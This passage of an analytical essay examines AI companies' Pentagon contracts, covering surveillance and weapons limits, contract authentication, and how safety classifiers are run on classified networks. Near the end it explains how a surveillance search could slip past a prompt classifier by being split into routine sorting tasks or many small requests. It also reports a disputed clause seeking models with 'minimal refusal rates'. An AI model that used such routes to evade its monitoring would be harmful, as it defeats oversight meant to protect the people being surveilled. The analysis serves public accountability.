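A contract term adds protection only if it forbids something that the law permits. Anthropic's two requested limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, would have done that. The fullest public account of the negotiations is *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who drew on public and private sources and warned that the private ones could be wrong. He reports that Anthropic's 2025 contract already contained both limits and had no clause allowing any lawful use, and that the Pentagon asked to renegotiate it. Neither side had published the wording. "Mass domestic surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, so the reach of that limit would have depended on a definition that outsiders have not seen.

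The paragraphs OpenAI published in February 2026 begin by allowing "all lawful purposes", then list limits that nearly all depend on existing rules. The Pentagon may not let the system direct autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or "Department policy" says that a human must be in control. It may not hand the system other high-stakes decisions that require human approval "under the same authorities". When it handles private information in intelligence work, it must follow the Fourth Amendment and a list of statutes, orders and directives. It may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act (the 1878 law that restricts the use of the military for policing) and other applicable law permit.

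OpenAI's announced red lines are much firmer than the contract. The company says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where another rule already requires human control. When human control is required depends largely on Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

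OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment to close the gap, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The restriction would rule out using its models in a missile or drone that has lost its connection. It less clearly rules out a drone that stays connected while a model in a data centre picks its targets. Anthropic reportedly thought the restriction made no difference, because its models would have run in the cloud anyway.

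The two sentences OpenAI announced on March 2 go further than the law. The first bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who now heads an advocacy group on AI policy, called this a new and needed restriction, since intelligence agencies are currently allowed to analyse purchased data on Americans. The lawyer Charlie Bullock also saw a significant improvement in the surveillance terms, but noted that the additions do not address autonomous weapons.

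OpenAI also announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement. This restriction appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the two quoted sentences, so readers would need to find out whether it is a contract term or an assurance officials gave during the talks. A new agreement with one of those agencies could also have different limits.

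Only second-hand accounts of Google's terms are public. During the talks, The Information reported that Google and the Pentagon were discussing all lawful uses, and that Google had proposed extra language to prevent domestic mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons (including targeting) without "appropriate" human oversight and control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed that the deal reached in April 2026 allowed "all lawful use". Axios also relayed The Information's report that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that Google's agreement rested on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

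Even less is known about xAI's agreement. In early March, thezvi reported that the company had signed a contract for classified work, but gave none of its wording. Given the January strategy, the natural guess is that the contract has an any-lawful-use clause, but xAI may have limits that it has not announced.

### What the qualifying words let through

"Intentionally" is the most important qualifier in OpenAI's March text. If an analyst searches for the contacts of a foreign suspect and the model returns records on several thousand Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody broke the clause because the analyst did not set out to watch them. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on an informal opinion from the head of a law firm, who noted that courts often place "intentionally" somewhere between purposely and knowingly. On that reading, the clause would not cover reckless or careless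 surveillance.

The word is reasonable because any large intelligence database contains some information about Americans, and a ban without the qualifier would put the Pentagon in breach by accident almost every day. But the qualifier also makes the clause harder to enforce, because a log is much better evidence of what someone searched for than of why. The drafters could have kept the allowance for accidents and also required the Pentagon to delete the Americans' records or report the search, but the published sentences include no such requirement.

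"Appropriate" is even harder to pin down. According to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, the department offered Anthropic a clause affirming that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this was a loophole, because if officials decided that an override was not appropriate, they would not have to keep one. Officials could have honest reasons for deciding that, such as a fear that an enemy might seize control of the override, but the clause would still have left the Pentagon to judge its own compliance.

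Google's public statement has a similar difficulty and is also ambiguous. The company opposes the use of AI "for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". If the last four words apply only to weapons, Google opposes all domestic mass surveillance. If they apply to both, mass surveillance would be acceptable with appropriate oversight. A comma would have shown which reading is correct, so anyone who obtains the contract should check whether it has one.

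More exact rules are possible, and two proposals would give an auditor something to check. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group Carson heads, wants a "five-second rule", arguing that an operator with less time than that may just approve whatever the machine proposes.

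Wording such as "not intended for" is weaker still. A manufacturer who writes that a ladder is not intended for use as a bridge has described the product, and perhaps limited its own liability, but the buyer has not promised to avoid that use. In a contract, the phrase can help a court work out what the parties expected, but it does not by itself forbid a use. The words to look for are "shall not" or "will not", with the government making the promise.

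OpenAI's additions contain "shall not", but the sentence about purchased data opens with "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit". Carson thought a lawyer for the Pentagon could argue that this is weaker than a plain prohibition. The firm that advised Howard thought the wording might at least help a court interpret the deal, because a contract depends on what both sides understood it to mean. The firm's view seems better, because a party that has put its understanding in writing would find it awkward, though not impossible, to argue the opposite later.

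### Who decides on a breach, and what follows

The published paragraphs of OpenAI's contract don't specify who decides whether the Pentagon has broken them. In practice the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, since they approve a use before it happens and know the facts. OpenAI might have to rely on its own monitoring to find out that there was anything to dispute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it is not for OpenAI to interpret the law. He has also said that the company would refuse an unconstitutional use even if the Pentagon considered it legal, and thezvi could not see how to reconcile the two positions.

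OpenAI's safety stack could block a request without waiting for lawyers to agree, but the contract affects what the stack may block. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared about the wording partly because they believed an any-lawful-use clause would make it unlawful to design a system to refuse lawful requests. He did not endorse that view. If it is correct, a company that accepts such a clause also needs an express term letting it refuse lawful requests. OpenAI says it retains full discretion over its safety stack, but the contract language it has published includes no such term. Turner says Google "can't veto usage".

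OpenAI names termination as its remedy: "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." Companies also have milder options against ordinary customers. Under its usage policy, Anthropic can warn a user, slow down or limit their access, suspend it or end it. Ending a military contract costs the company money and may leave soldiers without a tool they rely on, so a company is unlikely to do it over one bad search.

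The remedy may also be slow, because the standard disputes clause in federal procurement contracts requires a contractor to keep working while the parties resolve a disagreement. OpenAI's published paragraphs do not show whether its agreement has that clause.

The June memorandum makes termination even riskier. An agency that follows it will want contracts under which no supplier can cut off a system its people depend on. A company that cut off such a system, or tightened its filters without approval, could count as acting against the memorandum's policies, and doing so repeatedly would give the government grounds to end its contracts. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute about terms, before any breach. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack seems hard to reconcile with a policy that companies must not be able to prevent use. The parties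 may read the policy as covering only shutdowns and not the refusal of single requests, which both could be asked to confirm.

The people whose data an analyst searches are in the weakest position. They are not parties to the contract, they would probably never learn of the search, and they would struggle to enforce the clause even if they did.

### Bought location data, text by text

EFF notes that the Pentagon already buys data on people's locations, social media and web browsing. It describes how AI could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque by combining the website they visited, the accounts they followed and where their phone was during services. An analyst could have bought the same records ten years ago, but would have needed a lot of time to put them together.

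The table covers two searches of a location database that an agency has bought. The one-person search, which is the earlier example, traces a named American's movements over a year. In the mosque search, the analyst names nobody and asks for every phone that was at a certain mosque during Friday prayers. In both examples, the agency's lawyers consider the purchase legal.

| Text | One-person search | Mosque search | What it depends on |
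|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Forbidden | Forbidden if used to identify or track people | Consent; whether the results stay anonymous |
| Anthropic's foreign intelligence exception | Forbidden if it is domestic surveillance | The same | Where foreign intelligence ends and domestic surveillance begins |
| The limits Anthropic requested | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | "Mass" |
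| An any-lawful-use clause alone | Allowed | Allowed | The agency's reading of the law |
| GSA's March draft | Allowed, and vendor policy could not justify a refusal | The same | "Lawful Government purpose" |
| GSA's final clause | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | The scope of work, and any conflict with vendor policy |
| OpenAI's February text | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | "Unconstrained", "private information" |
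| OpenAI's March additions | Forbidden | Disputed | "Deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Google's terms, as reported | Probably allowed | Unclear | "Mass", "appropriate" |
| xAI's terms | Unknown | Unknown | Wording not public |

Anthropic's usage policy is the strictest of these texts. Besides banning the tracking of people through data collected earlier, it forbids customers to identify people from their anonymous activity, or to compile dossiers on them, for surveillance. It allows aggregated or anonymised analysis, so an analyst could ask how many phones were at the mosque each Friday but not who owned them.

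The limits Anthropic requested from the Pentagon are looser than its usage policy. The policy forbids tracking one person, while Anthropic's red line concerns mass surveillance, so a contract with only the red line in it would probably have allowed the one-person search. The mosque search is different because it involves going through the records of everyone in the database to find the ones that match. According to thezvi, the talks failed over nearly this issue. Late in the negotiations, Anthropic offered to allow some work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States, as long as it did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate", but insisted on that analysis.

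OpenAI's February text would probably not have stopped either search. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that data anyone can buy is not private, that a search with a stated purpose is not unconstrained, and that the listed authorities permit it. The text also requires intelligence activities to comply with directives that demand a defined foreign intelligence purpose. That might rule out a search made out of curiosity, but not one that began with a foreign suspect.

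The March additions rule out the one-person search, but lawyers disagree about the mosque search. Carson set out the argument that an "evil" Pentagon general counsel might make. The clause mentions FISA, where "surveillance" is a term of art for intercepting communications, so analysing purchased records would not count as surveillance. "Tracking" needs a particular target and "monitoring" has to continue over time, so a single search with no named target would be neither.

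That argument is clever but has weak points. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", while OpenAI's clause uses the broader phrase "domestic surveillance" and expressly includes the use of commercially acquired information. If analysing such information could never count as surveillance, those words would have very little effect. Courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect, though a court may never hear the case. The argument also stops working once the analyst picks one phone from the list and checks where else it has been, because the search then has a target. Carson did not predict that the Pentagon would make this argument, and thought the language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith.

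For Google, the answer depends on the contract's final wording, which outsiders haven't seen. If the contract bans "mass" surveillance, a search for one person would probably be allowed. The mosque search might also be allowed if the ban exempts surveillance with "appropriate" oversight and a supervisor signs off on the results.

### Does OpenAI's text fix today's law in place?

A limit that depends on the law gets weaker if the law does. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore keep to current standards even if those rules change. If that is right, officials could not loosen OpenAI's terms by rewriting a directive, and clauses that now only restate the law would add restrictions of their own if the law were relaxed.

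One phrase in the published text supports this, since it cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023. Drafters usually date a citation to identify a particular version.

The other references do not have dates of that kind. The text requires use to be consistent with "applicable law", which ordinarily means the law in force when someone acts. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of 1978" are parts of the titles and do not commit the Pentagon to the original wording, which Congress has amended many times. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work and which a president can amend alone, appears with no date. Almost all the legal opinions that thezvi had seen held that OpenAI was mistaken. He thought there was a case for the weapons directive, but was confident that the surveillance paragraph did not preserve the current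 rules. The March sentence on surveillance also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the law firm that Howard consulted called "a moving target".

The dated citation applies only to the testing requirement, under which the Pentagon must verify and validate AI in autonomous systems before deploying it. The preceding sentence bans directing autonomous weapons only where law or "Department policy" requires human control, and it gives no date for that policy. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive, the 2023 testing requirement might remain in OpenAI's contract while the weapons ban narrowed.

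In June, the president signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring it to review the directive every year. Anyone applying OpenAI's weapons clause after that should compare what the directive's 2023 text and the version now in force require of a human operator.

A contract clause that follows the law as it changes can also become stricter. The Senate committee's bill would write into statute the requirements for human judgment, the means to intervene, and records of target selection. If Congress passed it, the law would require human control in more cases, and OpenAI's weapons clause would forbid more without renegotiation. The bill would help less with location data, because its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals.

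OpenAI's contract may have a separate clause on changes in the law. Many long contracts do, and a few published paragraphs are not enough to rule one out. Bullock made the same point about the March additions, saying that without the full contract, the public can only decide whether to trust OpenAI.

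## Obtaining the contract and confirming which text is in force

Comparing a usage policy with a contract requires the contract's text, but outsiders usually have only fragments of contracts for classified AI work. Companies post a few paragraphs, reporters learn of others from sources, and lawsuits reveal more. Even official releases can be unreliable. In 2026 a government lawyer confirmed that a document was OpenAI's signed contract with the Pentagon, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

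### Why the terms are secret

An unclassified contract can have a classified annex. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders would find it very hard to show that this happened in an annex they have not seen.

Unclassified terms may be secret too. A standard clause in many Pentagon contracts forbids the contractor to release information about the work without the contracting officer's written approval, so a company that won't discuss its terms may be following that clause. OpenAI did not give that reason in March 2026. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, had promised a fuller account of the Pentagon deal but then told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share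 contract language with you."

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal records, but agencies can withhold material that falls under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court removed the requirement under Exemption 4 to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now qualifies if the company customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private. Agencies normally notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so an AI company can object to the release of parts of its contract.

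Agencies generally have to mark each redaction with the exemption they relied on. A company can drop its objection to releasing commercial information, though it cannot declassify a passage. Anyone who finds a passage marked "(b)(4)", for Exemption 4, can therefore ask the company to drop its objection.

The type of agreement also affects which clauses apply. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal procurement record, lists OpenAI's 2025 award as an Other Transaction Agreement. The Pentagon can use these agreements to develop prototypes without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. The regulation's standard clauses apply only if the parties write them in, so outsiders can't assume, for example, that OpenAI must keep working while it disputes a breach.

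A federal statute also exempts proposals for these agreements from disclosure under FOIA for five years, along with business plans and technical information that a company submitted in confidence. The exemption does not cover the signed agreement, but an agreement can incorporate the company's proposal by reference, and the company may have described its safeguards in that proposal.

Even finding out that such an agreement exists can be difficult. The journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website, does not have to list such agreements. The main public source was another federal database, which covered more than $100 billion in military AI contracts, but the Trump administration began phasing out anonymous access to it. Poulson also reported, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract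 records*, that the Pentagon had deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. An official defended the deletions by citing national security exemptions in the acquisition rules. Because records can disappear, it is sensible to save a copy of each one as soon as it is found.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knew exactly what a filter blocks could look for ways around it, and competitors would like to know a company's prices. The case for withholding the clause on who decides whether the Pentagon has broken a limit is weaker, because an enemy would probably gain little from reading it.

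### Company posts, leaks and court filings

The paragraphs OpenAI posted from its Pentagon agreement are probably accurate, because the Pentagon has the full text and could expose a misquotation. But OpenAI chose which paragraphs to post. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that the company could clarify the deal only by releasing the contract.

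A company's explanations of its contract deserve less trust than the passages it quotes. When asked whether the deal would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Defense Department, collecting such data.

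It also helps to compare a company's statements with each other. Altman wrote that serving intelligence agencies such as the NSA would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whereas OpenAI's post refers to "a new agreement". A modification might add only a page or two to the existing contract, so anyone checking whether the restriction still holds needs to look for modifications as well as new contracts. Carson doubted that the restriction was in the contract at all, but he is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds.

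Axios published the wording of the March additions on March 3, and it matches OpenAI's post. The match is limited corroboration, because both texts could have come from the same draft and neither shows a signature.

Leaks are often better evidence that a deal exists than of its terms. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) noted that the press had reported Google's agreement for classified work days before the Pentagon announced it on May 1. The announcement confirmed the deal but not its terms. Public statements can also leave the terms uncertain. When thezvi used them to piece together Anthropic's 2025 contract, he did not know how many of the protections he described were contractual.

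Journalists sometimes mislabel where a document came from. TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (2026) calls the Pentagon papers "leaked", although the government had released them under FOIA. The origin matters because a requester can ask the agency to account for an official release, whereas there may be nobody to ask whether pages are missing from a leak.

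Court filings carry more weight than press statements because lawyers need a reasonable factual basis for what they allege, but a complaint is still one side's case. In the complaint it filed against the government in March 2026, Anthropic described Claude as "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. Anthropic may have written "reportedly" because it did not know how widely the Pentagon used Claude, or because it was not free to confirm it. Sworn declarations and attached exhibits are usually better evidence than the complaint. If the government files an answer, it normally has to admit or deny each allegation, so a reader may learn which terms both sides accept. However, parties can ask the court to seal a contract, and classified material stays out of the public file.

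### What Anthropic's prospectus can add

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood. That gives the company a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear.

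Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026. The filing warned that the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand additional contractual protections. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks.

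A warning like this helps investors judge what might happen to sales, but it does not establish what the Pentagon contract allowed. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine, especially for government contractors. They are also one-sided, because companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

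The list of exhibits is a more promising place to look for contract terms. Securities rules require a company to file certain important contracts, but generally not ones it signed in the ordinary course of business unless it depends on them heavily. A company can also redact terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential, and another rule bars classified information from registration statements. A Pentagon contract might therefore exist but be missing from the exhibits because it is routine, too small or classified.

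A prospectus can also change between versions. On October 2, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) described warnings in the prospectus, more than three weeks before the public filing. The version filed on October 26 is labelled incomplete and subject to change. A reader looking for government terms should check the final prospectus, the exhibits filed with each amendment, and the company's quarterly and annual reports once its shares are trading.

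### What The Intercept's lawsuit produced

FOIA requests for military AI contracts often produce little. In *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, Joseph Cox asked the Pentagon for a contract with the data company Scale AI after the Navy told him the Pentagon should have it. In early 2025 he was still waiting, past the request's January 7 due date. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reported that documents the Air Force released about a generative AI contract worth more than $100,000 had whole pages blacked out.

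The Intercept got much further by suing, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit produced about 400 pages, including paperwork from the four 2025 agreements and some later amendments. The government redacted descriptions of newly added deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The Intercept found that all four companies had agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. The companies would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on their models' performance, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks their own technology might pose. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to companies assessing their own products and called for independent assessment.

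The contracts also describe refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, thought this cast doubt on the limits that companies later claimed to have placed on military use. The wording does show that the companies agreed to work close to their red lines. But it does not, alone, show that anyone agreed to build an autonomous weapon, because an autonomous system could also be a supply vehicle or a program that looks for intruders on a network.

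The most relevant document for checking OpenAI's promises is its amendment of February 27, 2026, which covers classified networks. An unredacted passage provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military, including in combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations), to help government staff set up and use the system. OpenAI has presented its cleared staff as a safeguard, but helping a customer use a product is different from supervising the customer. The amendment might give engineers a supervisory role under "System Oversight", but the government redacted that entire section.

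None of the released xAI or Google papers has an oversight section, but this does not establish that only OpenAI negotiated oversight. OpenAI's section appears in a 2026 amendment for classified networks. The released xAI and Google terms are earlier, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from those companies. OpenAI's section could also be weak, since its heading does not show whether OpenAI can stop a use or only receive reports about it.

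### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

Amendment P00003 later expanded the 2025 agreement with OpenAI. In the copy the government released, OpenAI's deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that the company accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

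According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the outlet had asked for final, executed contracts and told the Pentagon to exclude drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. When asked whether the version with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract.

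The Intercept also contacted OpenAI. The government's lawyer confirmed the document, but hours later said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

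Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, also suggested the document might be a draft, but he was not sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised to explain the mistake and then stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the correct one would follow, but could not say when. As of early December 2026, no corrected version appears to be public.

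OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Negotiators may exchange several drafts under one amendment number, and an official could easily file the wrong one with the signed paperwork. The signatures are on a separate document, so they do not prove which text the parties agreed to. But the government's own lawyer initially confirmed the text, and neither party has released the version it considers correct. The Intercept's own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued over copyright in 2024, is a reason to examine the publication's interpretation carefully, but OpenAI does not deny that the document came from the Pentagon.

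Evans denied that OpenAI had ever agreed to the language, while a Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement would be true even if the parties had signed the clause on February 6 and replaced it three weeks later. Both denials also concern specific wording, and a contract could ask for a model that rarely refuses without using the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

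OpenAI's February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but all the text beneath it is redacted. The deal therefore apparently still included such models, however they were defined. Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. It could mean something milder, such as not refusing to summarise a secret document about weapons. The released paperwork does not describe the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

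The released clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI but poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. The lawsuit could still establish which version is final, because agencies usually have to defend their redactions in declarations signed under penalty of perjury, which gives the signing official a strong reason to check.

### A checklist for authenticating a contract

These checks apply to a contract from any source. OpenAI's agreement shows why each one is worth doing.

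1. **Agreement number and legal parties.** OpenAI's is HQ0883-25-9-0012, and the company that signed it is OpenAI Public Sector LLC. Searching by brand name can miss agreements. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists a July 2025 award to AIQ Phase LLC for another "frontier AI" prototype, also with a $200 million value. CDAO did not name that company when it announced the four awards that month. AIQ Phase may be connected to one of the four, but the similar terms do not prove it. A company can also have several agreements at once. HigherGov lists a separate $3.5 million deal between OpenAI and US Cyber Command from October 2025, which may have different limits.

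2. **Version number.** In the Pentagon's usual numbering, P00003 is the third modification issued by the office that made the purchase. Ask for the first two and any that followed. Drafts can have the same number as the final text, so the number alone does not identify a version.

3. **Signatures.** Check that both parties signed, when they signed, and that the signature page belongs to the text. The best copy has the signatures in the same document as the terms. If they are separate, look for a title, date or page count on the signature page that matches the contract. The February 6 document shows why this matters.

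4. **Amendments.** Put them in date order and work out whether each one replaces the whole agreement or only certain sections. A limit in the original may have disappeared since, and a clause in an early amendment may no longer apply. The Intercept's accounts of the release do not mention a signed copy of OpenAI's March additions, so request that document by name. Without it, the main limit on domestic surveillance rests on announcements and press reports.

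5. **Incorporated documents.** Look for phrases such as "incorporated by reference" or "in accordance with", then get each document they refer to in the version that applies. These may include the company's proposal, its usage policy, a Pentagon directive or a classified annex. Government rules can themselves be hard to obtain. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) began a FOIA lawsuit on September 1 to make several agencies disclose the rules by which the government now governs AI.

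6. **Redactions.** Note the exemption beside each one, the heading above it and roughly how much text is missing. Then compare versions, since a passage that is blacked out in one may be readable in another. With OpenAI's February amendment, it is worth checking whether the paragraphs that the company posted are visible and whether the wording is identical. State laws on AI safety documents have separate redaction rules.

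7. **Independent records.** HigherGov shows that the recorded value of OpenAI's agreement rose by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, and that its end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. A genuine set of amendments should account for both changes. The Intercept's description of a two-year deal fits the new end date. These records need careful reading, however. The $2 million is what the government has committed so far, while the announced value is $200 million. The agreement also began on June 16, 2025, four weeks before the Pentagon announced the four awards together, so June is the date to use when checking which safety framework was in force.

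8. **Confirmation from both parties.** Ask the company and the agency, in writing, whether the copy is the complete text in force today, including all amendments and annexes. Asking only whether a phrase appears in an "active contract" leaves room for a true but unhelpful answer. If either party replies that the copy is a draft, ask for the signed version of the same passage.

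## Checking the model as it runs on a classified network

A complete, signed contract establishes what the parties agreed to do. Checking whether they are doing it requires examining the running system, and nobody sees the whole of that system on a classified network. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know what anyone asks it to do. The agency can find out what its staff ask, but it cannot read the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) the way a programmer reads code. A contractor may run the servers. Who operates the safety stack largely determines what each of them can check, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described almost opposite arrangements for operating it.

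### OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify"

OpenAI expects to verify its red lines through its cleared staff and the safety stack it runs in the cloud, partly by "running and updating classifiers". It also says it is not supplying models without safety training or with their guardrails off.

A classifier here is a program that reads a prompt or a reply and scores how likely it is to break a rule. It can block a request if it sits in the request's path, but if it runs alongside, it can only flag the session for a person to read. OpenAI has not said whether its classifiers for the Pentagon block requests or only flag sessions. The ability to update classifiers is valuable because a frozen one gets worse as users find new ways to phrase things. But updates also mean that the classifier running in June may differ from the one that ran in March, so any claim about what it catches needs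 a date. Some updates might also need the government's approval under the June presidential memorandum.

For OpenAI to verify anything, its classifiers have to cover every session, including requests that other software sends automatically. Someone with the right clearance and a work-related reason to see that operation has to read what the classifiers flag. That person has to be able to report a problem to someone at OpenAI who has the power to act but may have no clearance. A cleared researcher who found a serious violation might be able to tell OpenAI's board only that there was a problem. The contract may deal with all of this in its "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out.

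Some red-line violations are also much easier to detect from inside the safety stack than others. If an analyst asks the model to list every phone that was at a mosque on Friday, the request reveals the search. But if another program runs the search and sends the model a table of device numbers to sort, the classifier receives only a sorting task. Mass surveillance could also consist of thousands of small requests that each look unremarkable, and only someone comparing sessions would notice the pattern.

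Limits on autonomous weapons are even harder to check. If the model receives an image and returns the coordinates of three vehicles, other software determines whether a person reviews the coordinates before a weapon fires, and OpenAI's stack may not cover that software. The same problem applies to automated decisions about people, where it matters whether an official considers the model's score or simply accepts it. This is the best argument for having OpenAI engineers on site, since someone who helped set up the system might know whether it includes human review. However, their published role is to help the customer use the product.

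Unlike Anthropic's arrangement, OpenAI's gives the company a real chance of catching misuse. But the published details don't fully support OpenAI's word "verify." OpenAI also wrote in the future tense, one day after the agreement, so it was describing a plan and had no results to report.

### What Anthropic has sworn it cannot see

Anthropic described its own arrangement in sworn statements in lawsuits over its supply-chain risk designation. The most detailed is by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to AIChief, Ramasamy said Claude runs in an "air-gapped" government system that a third-party contractor manages. Like OpenAI's models, Claude Gov runs in a cloud, in its case Amazon's classified services, so the main difference between the two arrangements is who operates the safeguards.

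Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company can influence a model only before the Pentagon puts it into operation. After that, Anthropic has no continuing access and cannot directly see how anyone uses the model. The company has "no back door or remote kill switch", its staff cannot log in to change or disable the model, and it cannot operate or read any monitoring system there. The deployed model does not learn from use or change on its own, and Anthropic cannot push an update that the Pentagon has not approved.

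The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with what people produce. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

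The court concluded that the usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic would not learn that an analyst had used Claude Gov for the mosque search unless someone told the company.

The order describes a limited monitor in Claude Gov that deserves more attention from auditors. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the court did not identify who can. They may be the only systematic record of how often people ask the classified model for things Anthropic considers harmful. Someone with authority over the system could ask whether anyone keeps the scores, for how long, and whether anyone has looked at them. An agency might be able to release monthly totals, since they would contain no prompts.

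Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of control, because the government was arguing that the company might sabotage military systems. But the admission is embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety, because it means Anthropic can't tell whether its red lines are being respected. The government largely stopped disputing Anthropic's account, though it was well placed to do so. On March 17 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

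Anthropic's staff might still see something of the running system, but only if the Pentagon lets them. In the parallel appeal in Washington, Michael submitted a further declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, and it mentioned cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that any such engineer would get access only from the Pentagon and would work under its oversight.

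### What the government cannot see

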